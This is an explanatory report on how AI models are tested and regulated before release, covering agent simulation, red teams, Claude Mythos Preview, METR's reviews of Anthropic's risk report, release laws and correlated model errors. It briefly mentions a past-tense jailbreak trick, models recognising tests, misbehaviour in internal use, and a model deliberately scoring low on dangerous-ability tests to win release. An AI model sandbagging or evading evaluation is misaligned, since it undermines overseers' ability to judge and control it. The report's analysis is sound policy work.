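Both methods assume that people will ask a new model much the same things as before. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI said that many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common even a year earlier. A simulation based on year-old conversations would have contained too few of those requests. Using the latest conversations helps, but they don't include requests that people will make only after they discover what a new model can do. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore argue for continuous auditing after release. The GPT-5 data support this argument, because the rates of many behaviours varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models.

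Long tasks are harder to replay than chats. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read files, change them or contact other computers. Letting an untested model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. To check the imitation, a model was shown a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it wrongly picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitator could consult the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. But the original session helps less when the new model takes different steps from the old one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026)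 reports that a model built for very long tasks misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing tests had missed, and that OpenAI paused access to it.

Deliberate misuse is the hardest of the three to forecast, because an attacker who gets a refusal tries something else. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not adapt. A random sample of ordinary conversations also contains few attackers. Once an attacker publishes a trick that works, thousands of people can copy it, and the earlier failure rate no longer applies. Such a trick can be as simple as putting a harmful request into the past tense, which got around a model's safety training in research cited by Bengio and colleagues.

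Developers therefore also use *red teams*, people or programs that attack a model and change their approach as they go. A red team can prove that a weakness exists, but if it finds nothing, the attackers may have had too little time or access. For the most dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, a forecast failure rate is not enough to justify release, and developers add safeguards or restrict who can use the model.

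## Who decides that an AI system is ready for release

Developers of general AI models mostly decide for themselves when to release them. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to release the flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025. California and the European Union now require safety documents from the largest developers, but neither requires approval before a release. In November 2026 a British parliamentary committee proposed a regulator that could forbid a release. Such a regulator would often have to rule on weak evidence. When outside reviewers examined the safety argument of Anthropic, a leading developer, they agreed that the risk was low but doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

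### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. It gave access to nearly 50 partners through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the company wrote that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic argued that the software industry needed time to prepare, and Willison (2026) agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

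The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, compared Anthropic's decision to hold back the model with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, an early language model that proved harmless. This time, Anthropic had a specific danger in mind, and large technology companies had joined the programme. But thezvi admitted to taking Anthropic's word for the model's abilities.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company had models of this class in February and likely gave up much of a lead of several months because of the restriction, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations. On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

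Outsiders have since checked part of the claim. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos Preview on simulated multi-step cyberattacks and found a significant improvement (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). The research organisation Epoch AI then reviewed all the public evidence it could find. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding a flaw and writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) as separate skills.

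Mythos Preview was clearly much better at writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing power. The security company AISLE says that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a known flaw is easier than discovering one. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw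 in curl, a heavily audited code library, and raised four false alarms.

Some people had dismissed the fuss over Mythos Preview because GPT-5.5 seemed just as good. Epoch AI attributes that impression partly to testers having used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. Whether Mythos is better isn't entirely settled, because Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that outside testing put GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, level with Mythos at both skills.

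The answer affects how much one company's restraint can achieve. If a rival already had an equally capable model, Anthropic's caution protected the public only as long as the rival was cautious too. If Epoch AI is right about the seven months, other developers could be expected to reach the same level around November. A company acting alone can gain some time for repairs, but it can't stop the ability from spreading.

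### What a restricted release can reveal

Partners learned things about Mythos Preview that benchmarks would not have shown. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks found that it could chain several minor flaws into one serious attack, so a company that repaired only its serious flaws might still be exposed. Cloudflare and curl's maintainers also found that it raised relatively few false alarms, which saves a good deal of work for the staff who check each report.

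The partners' use of the model could not show how criminals would use it. Anthropic had picked trusted organisations with good reason to defend software, and their behaviour is a poor guide to everyone else's. If none of 200 partners had misused the model, the rule of three would put the rate of misuse among similar organisations below 1.5%, but that limit would not apply to ransomware gangs. The partners' ordinary work also could not show whether the safeguards on Fable 5 would hold against somebody trying hard to get round them, which is what red teams test.

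Unlike most staged releases, Project Glasswing was also meant to make the next stage safer, by having Anthropic's partners repair flaws before attackers had the model. When Waymo sends new software to a few cars, the company learns how the software behaves, but the roads stay as dangerous as before. The partners' repairs help only if they reach users, and an old phone that never gets updates keeps its flaws.

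None of this covers the months when only the developer has the model. Amodei dates the first Mythos-class models to February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is an outside review of the risk report Anthropic issued for that month, but it applies only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so outside scrutiny was lagging behind what the company had already built.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

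METR is a non-profit organisation in California that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. In October 2026 it reviewed the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) that deals with misalignment. That part is essentially a safety case. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment pervading a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm in many cases. Anthropic also lists weaknesses in the argument, including that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

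In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

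Why a model's risk is low matters as much as how low it is. If good training or strong safeguards kept the risk down, Anthropic could hope to have the same assurance about its next model. But if the risk was low because the model's abilities were limited, the assurance weakens with every improvement.

The review was also limited. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their effort as fairly light. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

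METR had far better access for a second review in November, with about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. The review examined the danger that AI speeds up AI research faster than anyone can control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold and had revised it since its previous report. METR thought the public report understated how much the work was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

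Readers can check little of this. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, but a regulator bound to secrecy could examine such evidence without publishing it, as drug regulators do with trade secrets. METR accepts no payment from the companies, according to KSL, but it relies on them for access, which they can refuse.

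METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that examining a whole company at regular intervals is a much more promising way to assess misalignment than examining one model when it is released. A misaligned model could do damage before its release, as soon as the developer's own staff start using it.

### What developers publish

Most developers give outsiders much less detail than Anthropic does in its risk report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and the Canadian company Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

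The scores measure written promises, which a company may exceed or ignore in practice, and other assessors might weight the criteria differently. The wording is more informative than the scores. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Several measured their risks against those of competitors, which would allow standards to fall across the industry without any company breaking a promise.

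A company can also rewrite its policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objects that the company's latest policy dropped a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility, according to thezvi. The flexibility may be necessary, but a commitment gives the public little protection if the company can drop it when it becomes inconvenient.

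Chinese developers publish even less. A 2026 count of 857 Chinese model releases found published safety results for only 31, or 3.6%. Outsiders can't tell how careful the developers of the other 826 were. Those developers may still have tested their models, since China's internet regulator requires a security assessment before a company opens a chatbot to the public. The assessment pays much attention to banned content, and companies seldom publish the results. China is therefore closer than California to requiring permission for release, but the public gets less information.

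### What the law requires before release

A law can require a developer to provide a document, pass an independent inspection, or obtain a licence. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines all three. Its strictest general duties apply to *high-risk* uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, and parts of education and policing. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible, and test for accuracy and robustness. The developer must then confirm through a *conformity assessment* that the system meets these requirements, and monitor it after it goes on sale.

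In education, the high-risk list includes software that decides admissions, marks pupils' work, watches for cheating in exams, or evaluates what pupils have learned to steer their further learning. These duties may therefore not apply to an AI tutor that only answers questions, but they probably do apply to one that uses each pupil's answers to choose the next lesson.

For most of the listed uses, including education, the developer carries out the assessment alone. Some biometric systems and many medical devices must be assessed by an outside body. A European company could therefore sell exam-marking software before any official has looked at it, provided the company has done the paperwork and vouched for the result.

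Schools will wait longer even for that, because the EU has postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other European safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The EU delayed the duties partly because the technical standards that developers would use to meet them were not ready.

Separate European rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must test them and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that the code requires developers to send their safety framework to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission can order a model off the market, but developers don't need its approval to release one.

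American states have concentrated on *frontier* models, the most advanced general ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers, and gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

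| Law | Main demand before release | Who checks | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Conformity assessment | Usually the developer | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general models | Testing and risk reduction | AI Office, which can ask for evidence | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework | No approval needed | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety framework | No approval needed | January 2027 |
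| Illinois SB 315 | Published safety framework | Independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | January 2027 |

California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating the company's own framework, but according to Stelling and colleagues, it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A promise only to "consider" a pause, for example, is hard to break. The fines are also small relative to revenue. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of that revenue.

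The Illinois audit is the strongest of the three checks because someone other than the developer has to carry it out. But an auditor who comes once a year can't judge each model before release. The Mythos class, for example, went from a restricted preview to general use in nine weeks.

None of the three state laws requires permission to release an AI system. Most medical devices in the United States need permission before they are sold, but the usual clearance requires only that a device resemble one already on sale.

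### Proposals for a power to stop a release

Five weeks before it published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain the safety concerns that led them to leave. It then put their evidence to representatives of those two companies, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The companies told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But SCL, a British society for technology law, reports that each company used its own definition of unsafe and judged for itself whether a model met it.

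The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. It objects that nobody has to produce an independently scrutinised safety assessment before deploying a high-risk system, and it finds that no authority can restrict or halt unsafe development or deployment. AISI can test models, but only with the companies' cooperation.

It calls for a bill in the next parliamentary session to create a regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could demand independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause dangerous training or testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment.

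The committee's most useful idea is to divide the decision. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk is acceptable. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Today most developers do all three jobs themselves. Waymo, for example, sets its own targets, gathers the data and decides whether its cars meet them. Splitting these jobs would stop a company from quietly adjusting the target to fit the result, though it would not improve the evidence. The plan remains incomplete until ministers set the limits, and the committee puts the lack of defined harms and thresholds first on its own list of gaps.

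Other committees and governments want similar oversight. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a body that could test new systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, *AI & Human Rights*, 2026). On 10 November Australia's government announced that it would require frontier companies to accept independent evaluation and report incidents promptly, under a new safety regulator. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee there wants evaluators to work inside the companies with "employee-like access". The committee also wants to limit regulators' use of some compulsory reports as grounds for penalties, since a company that expects a fine for every report has a reason not to look for problems.

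Anthropic has drafted a US federal bill and shared it with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require the largest developers to test for serious risks and accept regular reviews by registered outside evaluators, who would report imminent dangers to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control. The department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

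Most of the chatbot failures found so far would not meet that bar. The GPT-4o update was harmful because it encouraged rash decisions, which is not one of the three dangers in the bill. An unrestricted release of Mythos Preview might have qualified because of what the model could do to software. But in April, much of the evidence for that danger came from Anthropic, so a less forthcoming developer could have left the government with nothing to show the judge. The bill would also override some state laws, and thezvi doubted that it was clearly better than passing no bill.

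Amodei's own proposals go further. In a June essay, he argued that governments should be able to block releases. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. It also suggested that a developer with a much stronger model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. This delay would address METR's point about internal use, since a decision made at public release comes too late to control it. Amodei opposes a general pause.

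### Objections to requiring approval

Critics' first objection to such plans is that they favor the companies already in the lead. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to its own advantage. Smaller developers would have to spend a larger share of their revenue on outside assessments. If an assessment costs $5 million, a developer with $500 million in revenue spends 1% of its revenue, and a developer with $10 million spends half.

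Lawmakers have mostly responded by limiting the rules to large developers. New York's law starts at $500 million in revenue. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A compulsory wait before using a stronger model would also hurt the leading developer most, because its rivals could catch up in the meantime. Regulatory capture is therefore a poor explanation for this part of Amodei's plan, though it remains a fair question about a federal bill that would replace stricter state rules.

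Size limits could miss some dangerous models. AISLE's results with small models suggest that some dangerous abilities don't require a huge company. A small developer could publish a capable model's weights and nobody could take them back, which is why the British committee asks for stronger safeguards on releases that can't be reversed. A limit based on what a model can do would catch such cases, but somebody would have to test every model near the limit.

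Approval also takes time, which delays useful products as well as dangerous ones. Ludlam and colleagues report that people in the technology industry fear it would stifle innovation, because developers keep updating AI systems. People in the industry also doubt that one regulator could know enough about both hospitals and law firms. If every update needed a licence, either updates would stop, including those that fix faults, or the licence would become a formality.

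The committee proposes reassessing a system only after a material change. This is sensible, but developers are not good at telling which changes are material. Waymo's school-bus fault and ChatGPT's flattery both came from updates that the companies had judged fit to release. A better rule would require a quick check of every update, such as replaying stored conversations, and a full assessment only for updates that do badly on the check or add new abilities.

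The harm a delay does depends on who has to wait. During the nine weeks of the Mythos restriction, some of the organisations with the most to repair already had the model. Small hospitals and town councils did not, although flaws in their systems would be just as welcome to attackers.

The hardest objection to answer is that an approver would need tests that don't yet exist. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic itself warns that a claim of safety "is only as sound as the eval behind it". An "eval" is a test of a model. Results can change with the order of the answer options. A chatbot that refuses every question about suicide can score well on a test of refusals while failing people who need help. The best models had come close to the maximum score on every public benchmark Epoch AI could find for discovering flaws in source code. A licence based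 on poor tests could do harm, because buyers would trust it.

Some of what the committee wants can be done before anyone agrees on how to measure misalignment. Inspectors can demand access to a model, companies can report incidents and near misses, and whistleblowers can have legal protection. Stelling and colleagues' scores support starting with these measures. Combined, the best existing practices reach 75% of the scorers' ideal for governance, which covers matters like audits and clear responsibility, but only 39% for analysing risk. The power to halt a service after a serious incident also requires less science than the power to approve one in advance.

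When the evidence about a system's safety is inconclusive, the decision to release it depends largely on who has the burden of proof. METR's October review, for example, found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but its conclusion probably right. A regulator that required proof of safety might have kept the July models off the market, depriving users of them, perhaps for no benefit. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would have had to prove danger, so it could not have stopped the release even if Anthropic's conclusion had been wrong.

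Conditional approval would fit that evidence better than either. If a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, a regulator could approve it up to a stated level of ability and require a new safety case beyond that, much as Waymo's safety board can cap the mileage of new software. The regulator would then rely on tests of ability, which are more mature than tests of intentions but can also fail. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports a warning in Anthropic's risk report that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, either because someone instructs it to or because a low score would improve its chances of release.

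## What changes when many sectors adopt the same models at once

A regulator that approves models one at a time can miss dangers that arise only when many organisations use the same one. If a single model screens job applications, drafts medical notes and checks bank payments, one fault can affect all three. Even models from different companies share more mistakes than they would by chance, and a few companies supply much of the market. The evidence that shared faults cause harm comes mostly from theory, tests and simulations. Investigators have not established that AI caused any of the American bank and airline outages of November 2026.

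### Ten systems and one fault

Suppose ten hospitals each use diagnostic software that is wrong on 1% of scans, and a patient takes the same scan to all ten. If the programs fail independently, the chance that all ten get it wrong is 0.01^10, or one in 100 billion billion. If all ten use the same model, they may fail on the same 1% of scans, which would make the chance one in 100.

| For 1,000 scans, each read by all ten hospitals | Independent programs | One shared model |
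|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings in total | 100 | 100 |
| Scans that at least one hospital gets wrong | 96 | 10 |
| Scans that all ten get wrong | Practically none | 10 |

Sharing a model makes the second opinion worthless here, even though it adds no errors. The same applies to automated checks. If a bank uses one program to check another's payments, and each misses 1% of bad payments, both will miss 1 in 10,000 if they fail independently and 1 in 100 if they miss the same ones. Simultaneous failures can also overwhelm the alternatives people rely on when a system fails. A hospital whose software fails for a day can send patients to nearby hospitals, unless their software has failed too.

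Adopting the same models everywhere creates more risk than the sum of the separate cases when organisations back each other up or depend on the same emergency capacity. Where nobody would have caught the mistakes, ten errors do the same harm whether they happen together or apart.

### How a better tool can lead to worse hiring

Researchers call reliance on one algorithm across a whole field *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming of a single crop that one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each fill one job from the same candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own staff or an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, each taking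 the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

Suppose there are three candidates, two good and one bad:

| Where the ranking puts the bad candidate | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own staff | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| The shared algorithm | 10% | 45% | 45% |

The algorithm ranks the bad candidate first only half as often as the staff do. But if both firms use it, they hire the top two names on the same list, and the bad candidate is one of those two 55% of the time.

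If both firms use their own staff, the first to choose hires the bad candidate 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, the bad candidate is at the top of the second firm's own list 20% of the time, and another 20% of the time is second to someone the first firm has already hired. The second firm therefore hires the bad candidate in 40% of those cases, or 32% of the time overall. The chance that one of the two firms hires the bad candidate is 52%, which is lower than with the better tool.

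But neither firm gains by going back to its staff. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm hires the bad candidate 27.5% of the time with the algorithm and 28% without it. If its rival uses staff, the firm does so 18% of the time with the algorithm and 26% without it. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, some algorithm will have this effect however good the staff are. A sufficiently accurate algorithm chooses better than the staff even when both firms use it.

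### How often different models make the same mistake

Different language models often make the same mistakes, so organisations may not avoid much of this by choosing different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

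Some questions are more likely than others to lead many models to the same wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks, by estimating how strongly each question drew other models to the same wrong answer. Pairs of models still failed alike more often than that would explain. The excess was about 17% of the maximum possible for models that generate text in the most similar ways, and 9% for the least similar. Asking another model for a second opinion doesn't help if it gives the same wrong answer, whether the cause is the question or a similarity between the models.

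Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much information the overlap destroys. They used ten AI judges (five models, each with two sets of instructions) to pick the better of two answers. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The correlation was 0.21, so ten judges were worth about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

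Checking models in pairs can also understate how often all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs predicted that all the models would fail on only about 2%. The result rests on just 17 problems, and any mistake in the answer key would look like a failure by every model.

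Taking a majority vote among models does not reliably correct their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

People also make the same mistakes as one another, since they learn from the same textbooks. Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks in which models' answers resembled each other much more than people's did, but that is weak evidence about medical or legal errors.

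### How few companies supply the models

American firms buy AI mainly from two developers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of businesses in a sample from the payments company Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Since only 56.8% paid for any AI, at least half of the paying firms must have bought from both. Such a firm can switch if one service goes down, but the other developer's models will probably make many of the same errors. Four of the two companies' model lines, Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra, accounted for 69.5% of spending. The Census Bureau's adoption figures are much lower than Ramp's, so Ramp's customers may be keener on AI than other firms.

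Finance is similar. In the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 76% of the financial firms they surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. Three cloud companies served more than 80% of firms. Of the regulators surveyed, 48% also used OpenAI's models. A regulator who checks a bank's work with the same model the bank used may miss the same errors.

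Using different models does not protect against a shared outage if they all run in the same data centres. The Financial Stability Board says specialised chips are the most concentrated part of the supply chain and cloud computing is also highly concentrated. It cites a working paper that found links between ChatGPT outages and changes in trading volume and price swings, which suggests that many investors relied on one service. The Board also found little evidence so far that AI makes markets move together, the danger examined in simulations of herding among AI traders. Open-weight models reduce dependence on shared data centres because a firm can run them on its own computers.

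### Too few evaluators for too many uses

When many sectors adopt AI at once, they also compete for the people who can test it. The Pentagon's responsible AI office, for example, has filled only three of its ten posts. Garvey and colleagues found that, among 130 financial regulators, 48% named a lack of AI training as an obstacle to using AI themselves, and 47% named a lack of talent. Only 20% had reached an advanced stage of adoption, half the share among the firms they supervise. Regulators don't need to use AI heavily to judge it, but those who lack the staff to run their own models will struggle to test other people's.

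The Financial Stability Board (2025) reported in October 2025 that authorities' monitoring of AI in finance was "still at an early stage". Fewer than half of the authorities that answered its survey collected data every year, and none did so more often. Yearly data collection can miss a model entirely if its developer replaces it within months. The survey answers do not measure staff or budgets, so they cannot show how short of either the authorities are.

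Shared models should ease the shortage somewhat, because one good evaluation of a model can serve every sector that uses it. But a hospital and a bank put the same model inside different software and ask it different things, and Gringras's experiments with scaffolds showed how much such differences can change the results. Each use also needs its own point of comparison, so the work of evaluation grows with the number of uses, even if the number of models stays small.

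### Fewer organisations left to compare with

The best evidence about AI tools often comes from comparing users with people who don't have them, such as the Turkish pupils with textbooks or the Swedish women whose mammograms two radiologists read without AI. These comparison groups shrink as adoption spreads. More than half of American businesses paid for an AI product or service by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

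Suppose a researcher studies 1,000 hospitals to compare those that use an AI tool with those that don't. If half use it, each group has 500 hospitals. If 950 use it, the comparison is only about as precise as one between two groups of 95. The 50 hospitals without the tool are also likely to be unusual, perhaps because they can't afford the software or are especially cautious, and some of their doctors may use chatbots anyway.

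Researchers can still compare heavy users with light ones. In Ramp's sample, the median firm spends about $16 per employee a month on AI, while firms in the top 1% typically spend about $10,200. But Kharazian notes that the top spenders are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, so they differ from the rest in many ways besides AI. A lottery to decide who gets a tool first, which El Salvador could hold for its schools, gives a fair comparison only while some organisations are still waiting.

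### The outages of November 2026

Within six days in November 2026, failures hit American email, air travel and banking. The organisations involved gave these causes:

| Organisation | Start | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12 November | A bug from July |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | Excessive data traffic on old equipment after a router replacement |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug in its own systems |
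| United Airlines | 16 November | A technology problem, without details |

The Microsoft bug left more than 80% of the gateway servers for the company's office software unresponsive, according to PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chase, United restore services after technical outages* (2026) reports that the FAA halted departures nationwide for more than four hours. Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had outages on 17 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026).

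None of the published explanations blames an AI system. FOX 2 Detroit's *Is it AI?* quotes Microsoft as saying its outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". Chase and United said they had no sign of a cyberattack, but that does not rule out AI. Chase did not explain how its bug arose. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a congressional committee that nothing so far indicated a link between the outages. The head of the federal bank regulator called the Chase failure isolated, although his agency planned a deeper inquiry, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026).

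Experts in the same article suspect that AI contributed indirectly, because AI tools now find software flaws so quickly that companies install urgent repairs without testing them fully. Microsoft had fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. The theory is plausible, but the published accounts do not connect the FAA's router or Microsoft's July bug to such a repair.

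T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times that so many failures in so short a time were statistically improbable without a shared underlying factor. How improbable they were depends on how often such failures normally happen. If the country has one a week on average, six or more in a week should occur by chance about once in 1,700 weeks. If it has three a week, that should happen in about one week in 12. Reporters also look harder for outages after the first few.

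### What one widely used model makes easier

A shared model produces more evidence about its faults. Suppose ten companies each use a different model for a million tasks, and each model has a fault that occurs once in a million tasks. Each company will see one case on average, and more than a third will see none. If all ten use one model, they will together see about ten cases of the same fault, enough to reveal a pattern if somebody pools the reports.

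When many sectors use the same model, one repair can correct a fault for everyone. OpenAI restored the earlier version of ChatGPT in about a day, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original sepsis model three years after its replacement came out.

Raghavan, who helped to prove the result about hiring, has since argued with Hedden that critics exaggerate the dangers of monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) rejects the common objection that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people get one either way, and the candidate one firm ranks second may be the next firm's first choice among those left. A single algorithm is also easier to check for discrimination than the combined effect of dozens. Hedden and Raghavan accept that several algorithms together can draw on more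 information, but point out that one system could combine those algorithms. They are unsure whether that is practical, and the failed vote on Colombian law gives some reason for doubt. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

The simulations by Kim and colleagues support both sides. When 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, even though each firm picked its model at random. If the firms' choices of applicants had been unrelated, only 0.3% (0.75^20) would have got none. But when each firm had one job to fill, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model.

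The defence based on a fixed number of jobs does not apply to medicine. When a candidate is rejected, someone else can take the job, but nobody gains when every hospital's software misses the same sepsis patient.

Sending a change to everyone at once is also dangerous if the change is faulty, as ChatGPT's flattering update was. A supplier could instead update a randomly chosen tenth of its customers each week. Customers still on the old version would serve as a comparison group, and could take over some of the work if the update failed. An urgent security repair can't wait ten weeks, however, because attackers can study the repair to find the flaw, then attack customers who haven't been updated.
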